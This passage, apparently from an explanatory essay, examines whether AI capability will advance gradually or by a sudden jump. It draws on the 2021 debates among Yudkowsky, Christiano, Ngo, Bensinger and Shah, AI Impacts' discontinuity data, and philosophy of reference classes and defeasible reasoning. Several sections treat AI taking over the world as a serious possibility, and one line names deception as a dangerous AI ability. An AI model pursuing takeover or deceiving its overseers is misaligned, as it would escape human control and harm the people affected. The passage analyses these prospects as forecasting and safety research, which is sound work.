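This last idea has the same mathematics as a nuclear reactor. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f and teaches it to one other person, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − f) people before someone gets it wrong. Raising f from 90% to 95% doubles the average chain from 10 people to 20. If each person teaches several others, the average number of successful pupils per teacher can exceed 1, and a skill that would have died out may spread without limit. A small improvement in memory or attention could then have a very large effect on how much knowledge a group keeps.

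A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might pass the threshold long before building a house does, so the number of skills in a culture could still grow gradually. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive, but thought accurate copying would matter more where each skill builds on earlier ones.

Ngo was more doubtful about the second claim, because researchers also overlook simple and powerful ideas. He cited how AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. If an idea works better with more computing power, and computing power grows while everyone neglects the idea, its effect will be larger the later someone finds it. The aeroplane case is similar, with speed in place of computing power.

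Ngo also pointed out that developers do not directly design what a neural network learns. They may train it on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that it becomes good at others, as happened with GPT-3. They would then resemble evolution more than Christiano's reply assumes, because the abilities that matter most would be side effects of what they select for. This objection is weaker the more closely developers' tests match the abilities that turn out to be important.

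Ngo's two estimates, taken at face value, imply that Christiano's reply probably fails. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. A commenter asked why Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff, and he answered that the argument was already four levels deep. The human example supports one argument for fast takeoff, Christiano's reply weakens that support, and Ngo's objections weaken the reply. He was less confident at each level that the discussion was still about the right thing. This is a sensible reason for caution, and it applies equally to anyone who thinks Christiano's reply settled the matter.

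### What could people have foreseen?

In several of these cases, the main metric did not capture earlier progress. Aeroplanes became faster before they could cross the ocean, and chimpanzee-like ancestors may have become better at learning before culture could build up. The superconductors are different because there was no steady, unmeasured improvement. Experts had left a large region of possible materials unexplored for good reasons that turned out to be wrong. Before nuclear weapons, physicists had known for decades that atoms held vast amounts of energy, but they lacked a way to release it.

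The jump made by intercontinental missiles was even easier to foresee than the aeroplane's. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach a certain speed to cover a given distance. Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest requires about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of 1950s aeroplanes. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to break the speed record by a huge margin. A forecaster who looked only at past crossings would have missed this, but anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted a jump before the Soviet Union tested such a missile in 1957.

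Once physicists understood fission, they could predict roughly what a nuclear weapon would do, but this gave them only about six years' notice. Before then, Szilard knew what kind of reaction to look for but could not say whether any element would produce it. The history of chemical explosives was no help at either stage. Hardly anyone could have predicted superconductivity at 93 K from the theory or the trend, though its discovery at 35 K was a good reason to expect higher temperatures from similar materials.

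Yudkowsky imagines observers trying to predict, when humans first appeared, what would happen next from how often earlier adaptations had helped animals in several environments at once. He thinks they would have learned nothing useful from this. Ngo asks a similar question about chimpanzees, and suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could achieve.

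Yudkowsky accepts that trends sometimes allow a good forecast, when the graph is steady, the threshold is near and people know "solidly" what it corresponds to. The ranges of aeroplanes and missiles met those conditions, because the width of the Atlantic was known. Nobody has a comparable figure for general intelligence. Forecasters can plot AI's progress on many tasks, but they do not know which missing ability, if any, is limiting the effect of the others, or how much of it would be enough.

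## Arguments that prove too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of the argument against atheism that nobody can disprove God's existence. Nobody can disprove Bigfoot's existence either, so by this reasoning nobody should disbelieve in Bigfoot. Both sides of the debate over sudden jumps made similar objections in 2021. Yudkowsky said gradualist reasoning gives false predictions about people, and his opponents said his reasoning gives false predictions about startups and batteries.

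### The perfect island

In the eleventh century, the monk Anselm, later Archbishop of Canterbury, tried to prove that God exists from a definition of God as the greatest conceivable being. In outline:

1. Anyone who hears the words "the greatest conceivable being" understands them, so this being exists at least in the mind.
2. It is greater to exist in reality than only in the mind.
3. If the greatest conceivable being existed only in the mind, people could conceive of a greater one, which is a contradiction.
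4. So the greatest conceivable being exists in reality.

In *In Behalf of the Fool*, Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, argued that Anselm's proof of God's existence would also prove the existence of a lost island more excellent than any other land. Anselm disagreed. By the same reasoning, the island exists in the mind because people understand its description, and it must also exist in reality because otherwise any real country would be more excellent. Gaunilo wrote that if someone offered him this proof, he would either take it as a joke or wonder which of them was the greater fool.

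Anselm replied that his reasoning worked only for the greatest conceivable being, and promised to find the lost island for anyone who could apply it to anything else. He argued that people can imagine the non-existence of anything that has parts or exists only in some places, as an island does. The modern philosopher Alvin Plantinga instead restricted the argument to qualities that have a maximum. Knowledge has one, which is knowing everything, but one more palm tree would improve any island, so the phrase "greatest conceivable island" makes no sense.

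According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, Plantinga's restriction does not save the proof. There may be a best possible island, since too many palm trees would overcrowd an island. A critic could also replace the island with the highest conceivable score on a test that has a maximum. A restriction has to block every false conclusion the argument would support, not only the one a critic picked.

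The two proofs have the same form, so either both are valid or neither is. Someone who accepts Anselm's and rejects Gaunilo's must therefore find a premise that is true of God but false of the island. The critic does not have to say which of Anselm's premises is wrong, which helps when an argument is too vague to attack directly. But as one reader of Slate Star Codex noted, the comparison therefore shows that there is a flaw without showing where it is. The conclusion could also still be true for some other reason.

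### Testing a heuristic argument

Heuristic arguments need a more lenient test, because they claim only that something is likely. Readers of Slate Star Codex discussed a father who tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She replies that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Her reply refutes the claim that every criminal is a bad influence, but it barely affects the weaker claim that criminals are more often bad influences than other people are. The father could also narrow his argument by saying that King broke unjust laws in protest, whereas the boyfriend robs shops.

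Anyone whose argument about AI gives a false result elsewhere has the same two options. The test has four steps:

1. Write out the argument with a blank in place of its subject.
2. Fill the blank with cases whose outcomes people already know, choosing them by a rule that ignores the outcomes.
3. Count how often the premises hold but the conclusion fails.
4. Restrict the argument so that it no longer covers the failures, or lower its confidence to match the count.

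Anyone who restricts an argument should test it again, because the restricted version may still fail in some cases or may exclude most of the cases where the original succeeded.

The argument "large jumps are rare and X is a technology, so X will not jump" fails for 12 of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' survey (32%), because each of those 12 contained a large robust jump at some point. This overstates the failure rate, since the researchers were looking for trends that might jump, but an argument that fails so often cannot establish that X will never jump. The argument is much more reliable if it concludes only that X will not jump next year, which was true about 99.9% of the time in an average trend.

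The test depends on an analogy between the original case and the new one. People often disagree about whether the analogy is fair, and may also disagree about whether the new conclusion is false. *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains the saying that one person's proof is another's refutation. When a valid argument has an absurd-looking conclusion, one person rejects a premise and another accepts the conclusion.

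Bensinger and Shah disagreed in this way in the discussion among Christiano and colleagues. Bensinger imagined someone in 1800 learning that entirely new physics would make it possible to build a bomb that could destroy a city. He argued that if the rarity of enormous effects makes a sudden leap in AI very unlikely, it would also have made the first such bomb very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. He thought this was plainly the wrong conclusion to draw in 1800. Shah would have started from a probability of 5%, as he did for AI, and raised it on learning about the new physics. The first nuclear bombs did not destroy the Earth, but a single outcome can't show whether 5% was too low, so Bensinger's objection is inconclusive.

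### Could Apple find another Steve Jobs?

Yudkowsky's main argument against gradualism used the example of Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple. In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, he said that Jobs had looked for a successor with 90% of his taste in user interfaces and failed to find one, though Apple could have paid almost anything. Another successful founder had told Yudkowsky that it would be worth $100 million to hire someone who could do 80% of the founder's job. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing essays on how to think, expecting them to help many young people develop abilities like his own, and concluded that the plan had largely failed.

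He argued that gradualists should find all this surprising. There are billions of people, far more than there will be AGI projects, and their brains have nearly the same design. If the leading AI project must have close rivals, a leading designer should have even closer ones. The form common to both cases is roughly:

1. There are many similar candidates.
2. Anyone who finds or builds one nearly as good as the best will earn a huge reward.
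3. So somebody will find or build one nearly as good as the best.

Yudkowsky expected gradualists to explain Jobs away after the fact, which is what prompted his remark about "Heady occasions".

The Jobs example is poorly supported. Ngo asked for a source for the claim that Jobs had searched hard for a successor other than Tim Cook, who took over from him. Yudkowsky's source was his memory of a conversation with the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Ngo also said that Apple's share price looked very healthy.

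Even if Apple had searched for another Steve Jobs and failed, that would not show that no such person existed. A reader of the discussion pointed out that Apple would have had to identify the new Jobs, check that person's abilities without handing over control of the company, and persuade everyone else to accept the choice. Someone that talented might also prefer to start a new company. Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested that people who enter a field early tend to keep an advantage over more talented people who enter later.

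Christiano replied that he expects technologies to improve as they have before, just as he expects future elections to be like past ones. He saw no conflict between this and expecting people to vary greatly in ability. His reply does not depend on what happened at Apple.

Shulman went further, arguing that the data predict cases like Jobs. In his view, Jobs was an extreme draw from the distribution of chief executives, and research on the spread of ability, income and wealth implies that such extremes have few close neighbours. People who are exceptional in several ways at once are especially rare. Suppose a job requires five independent qualities and one person in 100 has enough of each. Only one person in 10 billion would have enough of all five, so a world of 8 billion people may well contain nobody suitable. If the standard is lower and one person in 50 has enough of each quality, about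 26 people in the world would be suitable. Positive correlations between the qualities would raise the number of suitable people in both cases. Markets also magnify differences in ability, because the best managers tend to run the biggest companies, where good decisions are worth most.

Shulman reaches a different conclusion about technology with the same approach. Data on innovation and market share lead him to expect the developer of a cutting-edge technology to be months to a few years ahead of its followers, often in a market with one dominant firm. He did not need to make an exception for Jobs, because he applied one method to two kinds of data.

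Yudkowsky's objection works against the general form above, which would predict a close substitute for every outstanding person, but not against a forecast based on how technologies have behaved. It also applies to only part of gradualism. The Jobs example is about the gap between the best and the second best at one moment, so it challenges the claim that AI developers will have close rivals, but it has little bearing on whether each year's best AI will be only slightly better than the last.

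One plausible reason why rival technologies stay closer together than rival people is that a company can copy a competitor's design, hire its engineers and buy the same machines, but Apple could not copy Jobs's taste. The comparison with Jobs would be a good one, however, if a developer's lead came from the judgement of a few exceptional researchers or from methods it kept secret.

### Startups that promised to change everything

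Karnofsky made a similar charge against the jump view. If he gave more than a 5% chance to the kind of jump that Yudkowsky and Bensinger described, he did not see how he could avoid giving more than 5% to countless startups that say they are about to revolutionize their industries. The startups' stories often sound plausible and, like the argument for a jump, depend on facts about some physical process, not on base rates. Karnofsky cited the investor Peter Thiel, who believes in looking for important secrets that few others have noticed. Thiel's investments have made a lot of money, but Karnofsky thought that none of the startups Thiel had backed to build ambitious physical technologies had come close to achieving its vision.

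The strength of this evidence depends on how many startups there were. If each had a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would fail is about 36% for 20 startups, about 5% for 60, and less than 0.01% for 200. Karnofsky gave no number, so his example can't show that 5% is too high. A proper count should also include only startups whose stories were as good as the story about AGI, and it is hard to judge fairly which ones were.

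Bensinger had already suggested a reason to treat AI differently. General intelligence has taken over the world once before, in humans, and no beverage has, so a forecaster should take the idea of AI taking over the world much more seriously than the same idea about a coffee startup. Karnofsky largely agreed, saying he had good reasons to think AI might take over the world that did not apply to other technologies, but he questioned whether there would be a sudden jump in capability. The human example shows that general intelligence can have enormous effects, but the two sides disagree about whether it also shows that AI's effects will arrive suddenly.

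Karnofsky's charge is strongest against the argument that a leap depends on unknown physical facts and so can't be very unlikely. The inventor of any untested battery or fusion reactor could make the same argument. The charge is much weaker against specific evidence that AI is close to a threshold.

Christiano's version of the charge was that anyone who expects jumps in general is wrong about batteries and solar panels nearly every year. A forecaster who gave every technology a 5% chance of a large jump each year would expect 15 jumps among 30 technologies over ten years. At the average rate in AI Impacts' survey, 0.1% a year, the expected number is 0.3. A general expectation of jumps therefore fails quickly, so the case for a jump in AI has to rely on something that AI does not share with batteries.

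Yudkowsky's argument does not prove too much, because he does not expect jumps everywhere. He groups AGI with humans and natural selection, though he thinks even these differ too much, and are too few, to give a proper base rate. He said his own theory had always been that AGIs are mostly like AGIs. But if AGI is so unlike other technologies, Bitcoin and the Wright Flyer are little evidence that AI capability will jump.

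Nate Soares of MIRI noticed that each side had the same difficulty applying the other's view. Yudkowsky and Bensinger could not apply gradualism without making bad predictions about Steve Jobs, and Christiano and Karnofsky could not apply the jump view without making bad predictions about startups. Both sides seem to have tested a broader rule than the one their opponents were using.

### If cheap copying caused jumps

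AI Impacts applied the same test to several arguments for a jump, including the argument that a developer could quickly make a huge number of copies of the first AGI. Nearly all products are much cheaper to reproduce than to create, so if this caused jumps, the group wrote, "we would see them everywhere".

This is the most successful charge on either side, because the example of the audio player explains why copying usually has no such effect: a new program tends to replace a slightly worse one. Suppose that N copies of the old program each do work worth v, and that N copies of the new one each do work worth w. Then

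total value after ÷ total value before = Nw ÷ Nv = w ÷ v.

The number of copies cancels out when comparing the new program with the old one. If the new program is 10% better, the total across all copies rises by 10%, whether it runs on a thousand machines or a billion. If the old program was almost useless, the total rises enormously, but the new program was already a jump before anyone copied it. AI Impacts accepts that copying would have spread the effects quickly if someone had built human-level AGI at the time of its writing. It thinks copying can amplify a jump, but finds it hard to see how copying could cause one.

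The calculation assumes that people were already running the old program on the same number of machines. That may be false if the old program was not quite worth its running costs. Suppose an AI worker costs $100 a day to run. Nobody would pay for a version that does $95 of work, but one that does $105 could be running on every available computer within weeks. The number of AI workers would jump, although the profit on each would be only $5 a day. In practice the change would probably be less abrupt. The comparison between people and machines varies from task to task, as AI Impacts says, so businesses would already have been using the older version for the tasks it did best.

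A related argument is that by the time developers find a good AGI design, they should have enough hardware to run a vast number of AGIs. Finding a design seems to take much more computing power than training one system, which in turn takes much more than running it. AI Impacts again answers that the new systems would only replace somewhat worse ones, but acknowledges that it may not have understood a stronger form of the argument.

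The group's reply to the argument from uneven skills, which it illustrated with self-driving cars and bicycle safety, is weaker. It says that replacing people with machines rarely causes large jumps, and that people can often use a machine's strengths before the machine can do the whole job. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. But the group admits that drivers can't use a computer's speed in the same way. It also concedes that it may have missed jumps of this kind elsewhere, because they can be hard to measure or can look like the first appearance of a new product. Its reply that we would see such jumps everywhere if the argument were right therefore works only if somebody has looked in the right places.

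### Restrictions and excuses

Most of these arguments pass the test only with a restriction, and some restrictions are just excuses. A restriction is more credible if its author stated it before the awkward case came up and can explain why it should matter. It also helps if the restriction sometimes works against its author, for example by excluding useful evidence.

By this standard, the gradualists' restriction to metrics that people care about is principled. AI Impacts made it in its 2018 review, three years before the argument about Jobs. The group also made the testable prediction that the distance a dollar buys should be jumpier for Xootr scooters than for scooters in general, and jumpier for scooters in general than for all forms of transport. The likely reason is that a broader metric already includes older ways of doing the same job. But the restriction leaves out dangerous abilities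 such as deception.

It would be better for a gradualist to count the superconductors of 1987 as a failure of the argument, and to be less confident in it, than to add an exception for fields in which most experts share a mistaken assumption. The exception fits this case, but nobody could have applied it in 1985, because experts who knew that the assumption was mistaken would have dropped it. Nobody can apply it to AI today either.

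People who expect a sudden jump can make the same mistake. They may reasonably say that AGI differs from earlier AI. But if their only reason for denying that a system is AGI is that it arrived without a jump, no amount of smooth progress could count against their view. They need to say beforehand which abilities would make a system general.

### Two arguments rewritten

A gradualist might argue that thousands of people are competing to build better AI for an enormous prize, so no developer will ever get far ahead. This is the form that fails for Steve Jobs. A more defensible version would be:

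1. In large and well-funded industries, the leading developer has usually been months to a few years ahead on the measures that customers care about.
2. AI is such an industry, and rivals can mostly copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and buy the same hardware.
3. So the leading AI developer will probably be no more than a few years ahead on those measures.

This version makes no prediction about exceptional people. Researchers can also check its first premise industry by industry. However, it is less reassuring than the original, because it allows for a two-year lead and doesn't cover what a developer could do with that lead if AI research became much faster.

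A defender of the jump view might argue that nobody knows what general intelligence requires, so a sudden leap to superhuman AI can't be very unlikely. This is the form that fails for startups. It could become:

1. Human brains are very similar to those of chimpanzees, but human abilities are far more general.
2. This is some evidence that a single missing insight could make AI far more general within a short time.
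3. So a jump is more likely in AI than in an ordinary technology, by an amount that depends on how likely it is that such an insight is still missing.

The third step can be written as a formula. Let m be the probability that AGI still requires a major insight, j the probability that finding it would cause a jump, and b the probability of a jump if no such insight is missing. Then

probability of a jump = m × j + (1 − m) × b.

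Suppose b is 5%, the starting estimate Shah used for AI, and j is 50%. The probability of a jump is then 9.5% if m is 10%, and 32% if m is 60%. Soares thought m was one of the main differences between the two camps, since Yudkowsky believed large insights were still missing and Christiano did not. A startup founder could use the same formula, but would need separate evidence that the company had found a major insight and that the insight would transform its industry. Without that evidence, the founder's estimate should stay close to b, which is probably well below 5% for most startups.

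## When a heuristic may be set aside

A forecaster who knows only that AI is a technology can do no better than a base rate. A forecaster who knows more has to decide when that knowledge should outweigh or replace the base rate. Bensinger and Shah argued about this for several days in September 2021, in the discussion among Christiano and colleagues. Bensinger thought people already knew enough about general intelligence to ignore how other technologies had developed. Shah thought they should start from the record of other technologies and depart from it only for a specific reason.

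They did not disagree about the historical record. Bensinger compared history to a well-designed game, in which gaining one level never makes a character a god relative to players one level below. But he added that one character, humanity, had done things that suggested it was using a cheat code.

### The bookshop and the superbomb

Bensinger's bookshop example concerns someone looking for a particular book. Suppose that one shop in 50 is a bookshop and that 60% of bookshops stock the title. The chance of finding it in a randomly chosen shop is then 1.2%. A customer who is already standing in a bookshop should put the chance at 60%, and the 1.2% no longer matters:

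P(has the book | a shop, and a bookshop) = P(has the book | a bookshop).

Bensinger thought the same was true of AGI. In his view, building it is like inventing a new human, so the fact that steam engines and telescopes did not take over the world is irrelevant.

However, the customer can use the rate for bookshops instead of the rate for shops. Bensinger's argument removes one estimate without supplying another, because the class of general intelligences that took over the world has only one member, and the two camps disagree about whether even that case was a jump in the relevant sense. He would fill the gap by studying how intelligence works.

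He makes the same point with the example of a bomb. If an alien told someone in 1800 that new physics would make city-destroying bombs possible, that person could learn almost nothing from the history of ships and buildings about how powerful the bombs could be.

He also used the example to separate two sources of surprise. He thought the idea of a lone inventor building the first such bomb in a basement sounded absurd mostly because the bomb itself did. Suppose someone in 1800 thought there was a 0.1% chance that city-destroying bombs were possible and, if they were, a 10% chance that a lone inventor would build the first one. The chance of both is 0.01%. After the alien's message, it rises to 10%, although the alien didn't mention inventors.

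Both sides of the AI debate already accept that AGI would transform the world, so they should not count the strangeness of that idea again as evidence against a sudden arrival. This does not affect Shah's 5% starting estimate, because that came from how often technologies have sudden effects.

### The skeleton in Alice's house

People often rely, as Shah did, on a pattern whose cause they don't know. A visitor who finds the shops shut every Sunday should expect them to be shut next Sunday. If she learns that they shut because of a law that exempts pharmacies, she will know to set the pattern aside when she needs a pharmacy.

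Shah's example of whether Alice has a fake skeleton answers the complaint that base rates ignore the case in question. Someone who knows almost nothing about Alice can only point out that the other people they have met don't have one. They would learn more by studying Alice than by studying Bob and Carol, but until they do, Shah said, they can still bet against the skeleton at 10 to 1. Learning that Alice loves Halloween should raise their estimate that she has one, but much less than learning about her haunted house would.

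Anyone deciding whether to set a heuristic aside should not count related details twice. Nearly everyone who runs a haunted house loves Halloween, so learning that someone loves Halloween adds almost nothing if we already know they run a haunted house. Similarly, "AI could become general" and "AI could work like a brain" may be two descriptions of one reason to expect a jump.

Ngo thought Bensinger was underrating history, since it can teach several lessons at once. A fact about AI can make one of Ngo's three lessons irrelevant without affecting the others. If intelligence has little in common with explosives or bridges, similarities between fields will not help much, although Ngo noted that some laws, such as those of statistics, apply in many fields. The rarity of great insights would still matter, because if one route to AGI needs a great leap and another does not, developers are more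 likely to find the one that does not. If people usually exaggerate how much new technologies differ from old ones, a strong feeling that AI is different is also weak evidence that it is.

Bensinger preferred to study the physics, partly because people can always suggest another bias that pushes the other way. This argument is convincing about how powerful a bomb or an AGI could be, but less so about how suddenly developers will reach that power, which depends partly on how research usually proceeds.

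### From 5% to 34%

Suppose a forecaster using Shah's approach starts with a 5% chance of a sudden jump, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that AI has a feature ten times as common among technologies that jump as among those that do not, perhaps 30% compared with 3%. The odds rise to 10 to 19, or a chance of about 34%. The same feature would have a very different effect on a forecaster who started from a different probability.

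| How common the detail is among technologies that jump, compared with the rest | Starting from 1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as common | 0.5% | 2.6% | 14% |
| Twice as common | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| Ten times as common | 9% | 34% | 76% |
| A hundred times as common | 50% | 84% | 97% |

Sempere posted the 24% figure, for big jumps among 50 technologies, in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*. Shah replied that it was a reasonable estimate for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that other facts about AI would take him well below 5% if he ignored the possibility that his reasoning was wrong. Another reader pointed out that a rate for a field's whole history is too high for the point at which AI becomes AGI. For example, if a jump were equally likely in any of ten stages of AI's development, the chance of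 one in the stage that includes AGI would be 2.4%.

The dispute is then whether any detail about AI justifies a much higher probability of a sudden jump. New physics was such a detail for nuclear weapons, and Shah saw nothing like it in AI. Bensinger replied that he was not relying on mysterious new principles, because humans are a known example of general intelligence. He said a closer comparison would be a bomb that used processes like those in the Sun.

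Shah thought that telling people in 1800 that a bomb could use "processes like the ones found in the Sun" would be informative only if they knew that the Sun could not be an ordinary fire. If they thought it was a very large fire, they would expect a larger ordinary bomb. He also warned that the wording could mislead, since nobody would mention those processes unless they were unusual. The phrase "processes like those in the human brain" may make AI sound exceptional in the same way. Shah saw no reason to think that the brain was different in kind from existing neural networks.

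By the end, Shah and Bensinger nearly agreed about method. Shah accepted Bensinger's last point about nuclear weapons, but still thought the question mostly depended on whether AGI would involve anything comparable to new physics. He guessed that it would not, and was more confident of this if AGI was coming soon. That makes sense, because there would be less time for anyone to replace current methods.

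Details about a technology can also lower the estimated chance of a jump. A reader of the discussion argued that the first nuclear bombs were powerful because physicists had worked out the theory beforehand, whereas engineers developed early steam engines by trial and error. Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot described the ideal engine cycle. If this pattern is general, it counts against a jump in AI, since developers improve neural networks largely by experiment. But two examples are far too few to estimate how much.

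### Choosing the class

The starting figure depends on which class we put AI in, and philosophers have found no general way to choose, a difficulty they call the reference class problem. One person may be a smoker, a cyclist and a lawyer, and each of these groups has a different average lifespan. In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek (2023) says that the right class intuitively reflects all the evidence relevant to how long someone will live. But it is unclear which evidence is relevant unless we already use probabilities. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem also affects theories that don't define probability as a frequency.

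A common rule, associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. The narrow classes for AI have hardly any reliable statistics. Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' survey contained a large jump, but even if 78% of such trends did, a sample of two would contain no large jumps about one time in twenty.

Forecasters don't have to choose a single class. They can treat the evidence from the broad class as if it were worth k additional cases in the narrow one:

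blended rate = (k × broad rate + jumps in the narrow class) ÷ (k + cases in the narrow class).

Of the other 32 trends in the survey, 12 had a large robust jump, a rate of 37.5%. Combining this with the six jump-free performance measures gives 17% if k is 5 and 29% if k is 20. These figures only illustrate the method, since the researchers were looking for jumps and each trend covers a long period. The forecaster chooses k based on how similar they think the two classes are, so the estimate still depends on their judgement, but the formula makes that judgement explicit.

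More data may not solve the reference class problem for the arrival of AGI, which is a single case. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

### Evidence against a conclusion, and evidence against an inference

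Arguments from base rates are defeasible, meaning they can support a conclusion well, but new information can remove that support without refuting any premise. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises don't support the conclusion in this case.

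In Pollock's example, someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, whom they trust, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony but is not evidence about the colour of swans, and Herbert could still be right by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of an object that looks red. Learning that the light shining on it is red removes the reason to think it is red, but does not show that it is some other colour.

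An AI system that suddenly became far more capable than its predecessors would rebut the conclusion that AI capability will not jump, whereas Bensinger's bookshop example can only undercut the argument for it. Even if he is right that the history of technology has no bearing on AI, it does not follow that a jump is probable. Forecasters would need other evidence to say how likely one is.

Gradualists can make a similar mistake by answering an undercutting argument with more history. If smooth progress elsewhere is not evidence about AI, a thousand smooth trends are no better than 38. They would do better to challenge the undercutting argument. Pollock points out that Simon's remark makes it reasonable again to believe that all swans are white, because it removes the only reason for doubt. Shulman's doubts about a special innovation in the human brain could similarly help gradualism by weakening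 the main reason to treat intelligence as an exception.

Pollock also considers what to believe when Jones says it is raining and Smith, who is just as reliable, says it is not. He concludes that we should believe neither. A forecaster who finds the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb equally good comparisons for AGI is in much the same position, and should not confidently expect either a gradual or a sudden arrival.

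Pollock's treatment of lotteries applies especially well to base rates. Each ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets will almost certainly lose, but one of them will win. Pollock thinks a ticket holder should conclude only that the ticket is very unlikely to win, not that it will lose. Similarly, forecasters can call a jump unlikely for each technology on a list and still be almost sure that at least one of them will jump.

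### The dispute over the "outside view"

Taking the outside view means predicting from the statistics of similar cases and ignoring the details of the present one. Experiments show that this sometimes works better than detailed planning. In one experiment, people who described exactly how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group only gave a date, and expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

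Yudkowsky discusses this experiment in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He agrees that a student who always finishes essays a day before the deadline should expect to do so again, and that the prediction needs no further analysis. The student has written many similar essays under similar conditions, so predicting the next one is like drawing another ball from the same barrel.

He denied that anyone had such a barrel for AI. A contributor to the forum LessWrong had classed belief in an AI takeoff with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson instead compared a takeoff to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each brought faster growth, with doubling times of 34 million years, 230,000 years, 860 years and eventually about 15 years. Hanson extrapolated a doubling time of a week or two for the next phase. Repeating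 the earlier speedups, which ranged from 57-fold to 267-fold, would give about 3 to 14 weeks, so people who agree on the class can still forecast different doubling times.

Yudkowsky said that if he had to play "reference class tennis", his reference class would contain the origin of life and the beginning of human design. After those events, he said, anyone who had predicted continuity would have looked far too cautious.

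Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people used the outside view to end the discussion. Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He thought that inside and outside views differ only in degree, and that the real issue was whether their concepts are well grounded. He asked what track record other people had when reasoning with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a fair question, because causal arguments about new technologies also have a success rate, and those who prefer them rarely say what it is.

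Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about this for years. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said that no past situation was similar enough to AI to allow an outside view, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing did not require the cases to be so similar.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo came to think the term “outside view” was harmful. His post *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists many things people call by this name, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved reference classes. Experiments support some uses of reference classes, but people give the same credit to methods those experiments didn't test. Kokotajlo recommended naming the specific method instead. A reviewer of his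 post disagreed with dropping the term altogether, and a commenter still found it helpful for distinguishing arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms.

Kokotajlo also quotes someone who said that since nobody has seen an AGI takeoff, forecasters have to use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. He later debated a newer version of the question, whether AI is a "normal technology", with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast.

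### Rules that are almost always right

A rule can be right nearly every time and still add no information. In an essay about heuristics that almost always work, Scott Alexander imagines a security guard who assumes that every noise is the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but the words "there are no robbers" written on a rock would be right just as often.

Another of Alexander's examples is a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Suppose the lava changes colour in 80% of the years with an eruption and 5% of the years without one. A colour change then raises the chance of an eruption from 0.1% to 1.6%. An adviser who always says the volcano is safe will rarely be wrong, but will never warn anyone when the danger is 16 times higher than usual.

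Consulting more advisers makes this worse if people take their agreement as evidence. If five advisers each check a separate, independent sign as reliable as the lava, and none sees anything unusual, the chance of an eruption falls to about 1 in 2.4 million. If they only repeat the rule, the chance is still 1 in 1,000. Likewise, five experts who doubt a jump in AI because technologies seldom jump have given only one reason for doubt.

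*Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, defends such rules. It argues that a real guard who ignored most noises would still react to the sound of things being smashed, and that following up every unlikely danger may be too expensive. Alexander describes a doctor who tells all her patients that they will be fine. The reply supposes that she sees 160,000 patients in forty years and misses three cancers, one of them untreatable. Preventing the other two deaths would mean investigating about 80,000 people for each life saved. At $100 per investigation, each life would cost $8 million to save, not counting the harm from false alarms.

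Standard scores differ in how they treat a futurist who gives every upheaval almost no chance, so the reply is only partly right that such a futurist will do terribly when one happens. Suppose one of 1,000 possible upheavals occurs. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared errors so that lower is better, someone who gave them all a 0% chance would score 0.001000 and someone who gave them all 0.1% would score 0.000999. A logarithmic score would penalize the first forecaster infinitely. A good average record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a gradualist's forecasts of rare jumps are any good.

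The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to the environment where people use it. One of Alexander's characters hires whoever has the most experience and went to the best college. *Rock is Strong* suggests that this might work well while few employers do it. Once many do, the rule will attract applicants with the right credentials whom better employers have rejected.

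The gradualist argument also depends on how research is done. The smooth trends of the past came from research done mainly by people, in fields where rivals could usually see one another's products. If AI did nearly all the research inside one company that released little, those trends would be a much less reliable guide to future progress. That would weaken the gradualist argument without showing that a jump was likely. Outsiders could at least partly check whether research had changed in this way.

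### Grounds for dismissal

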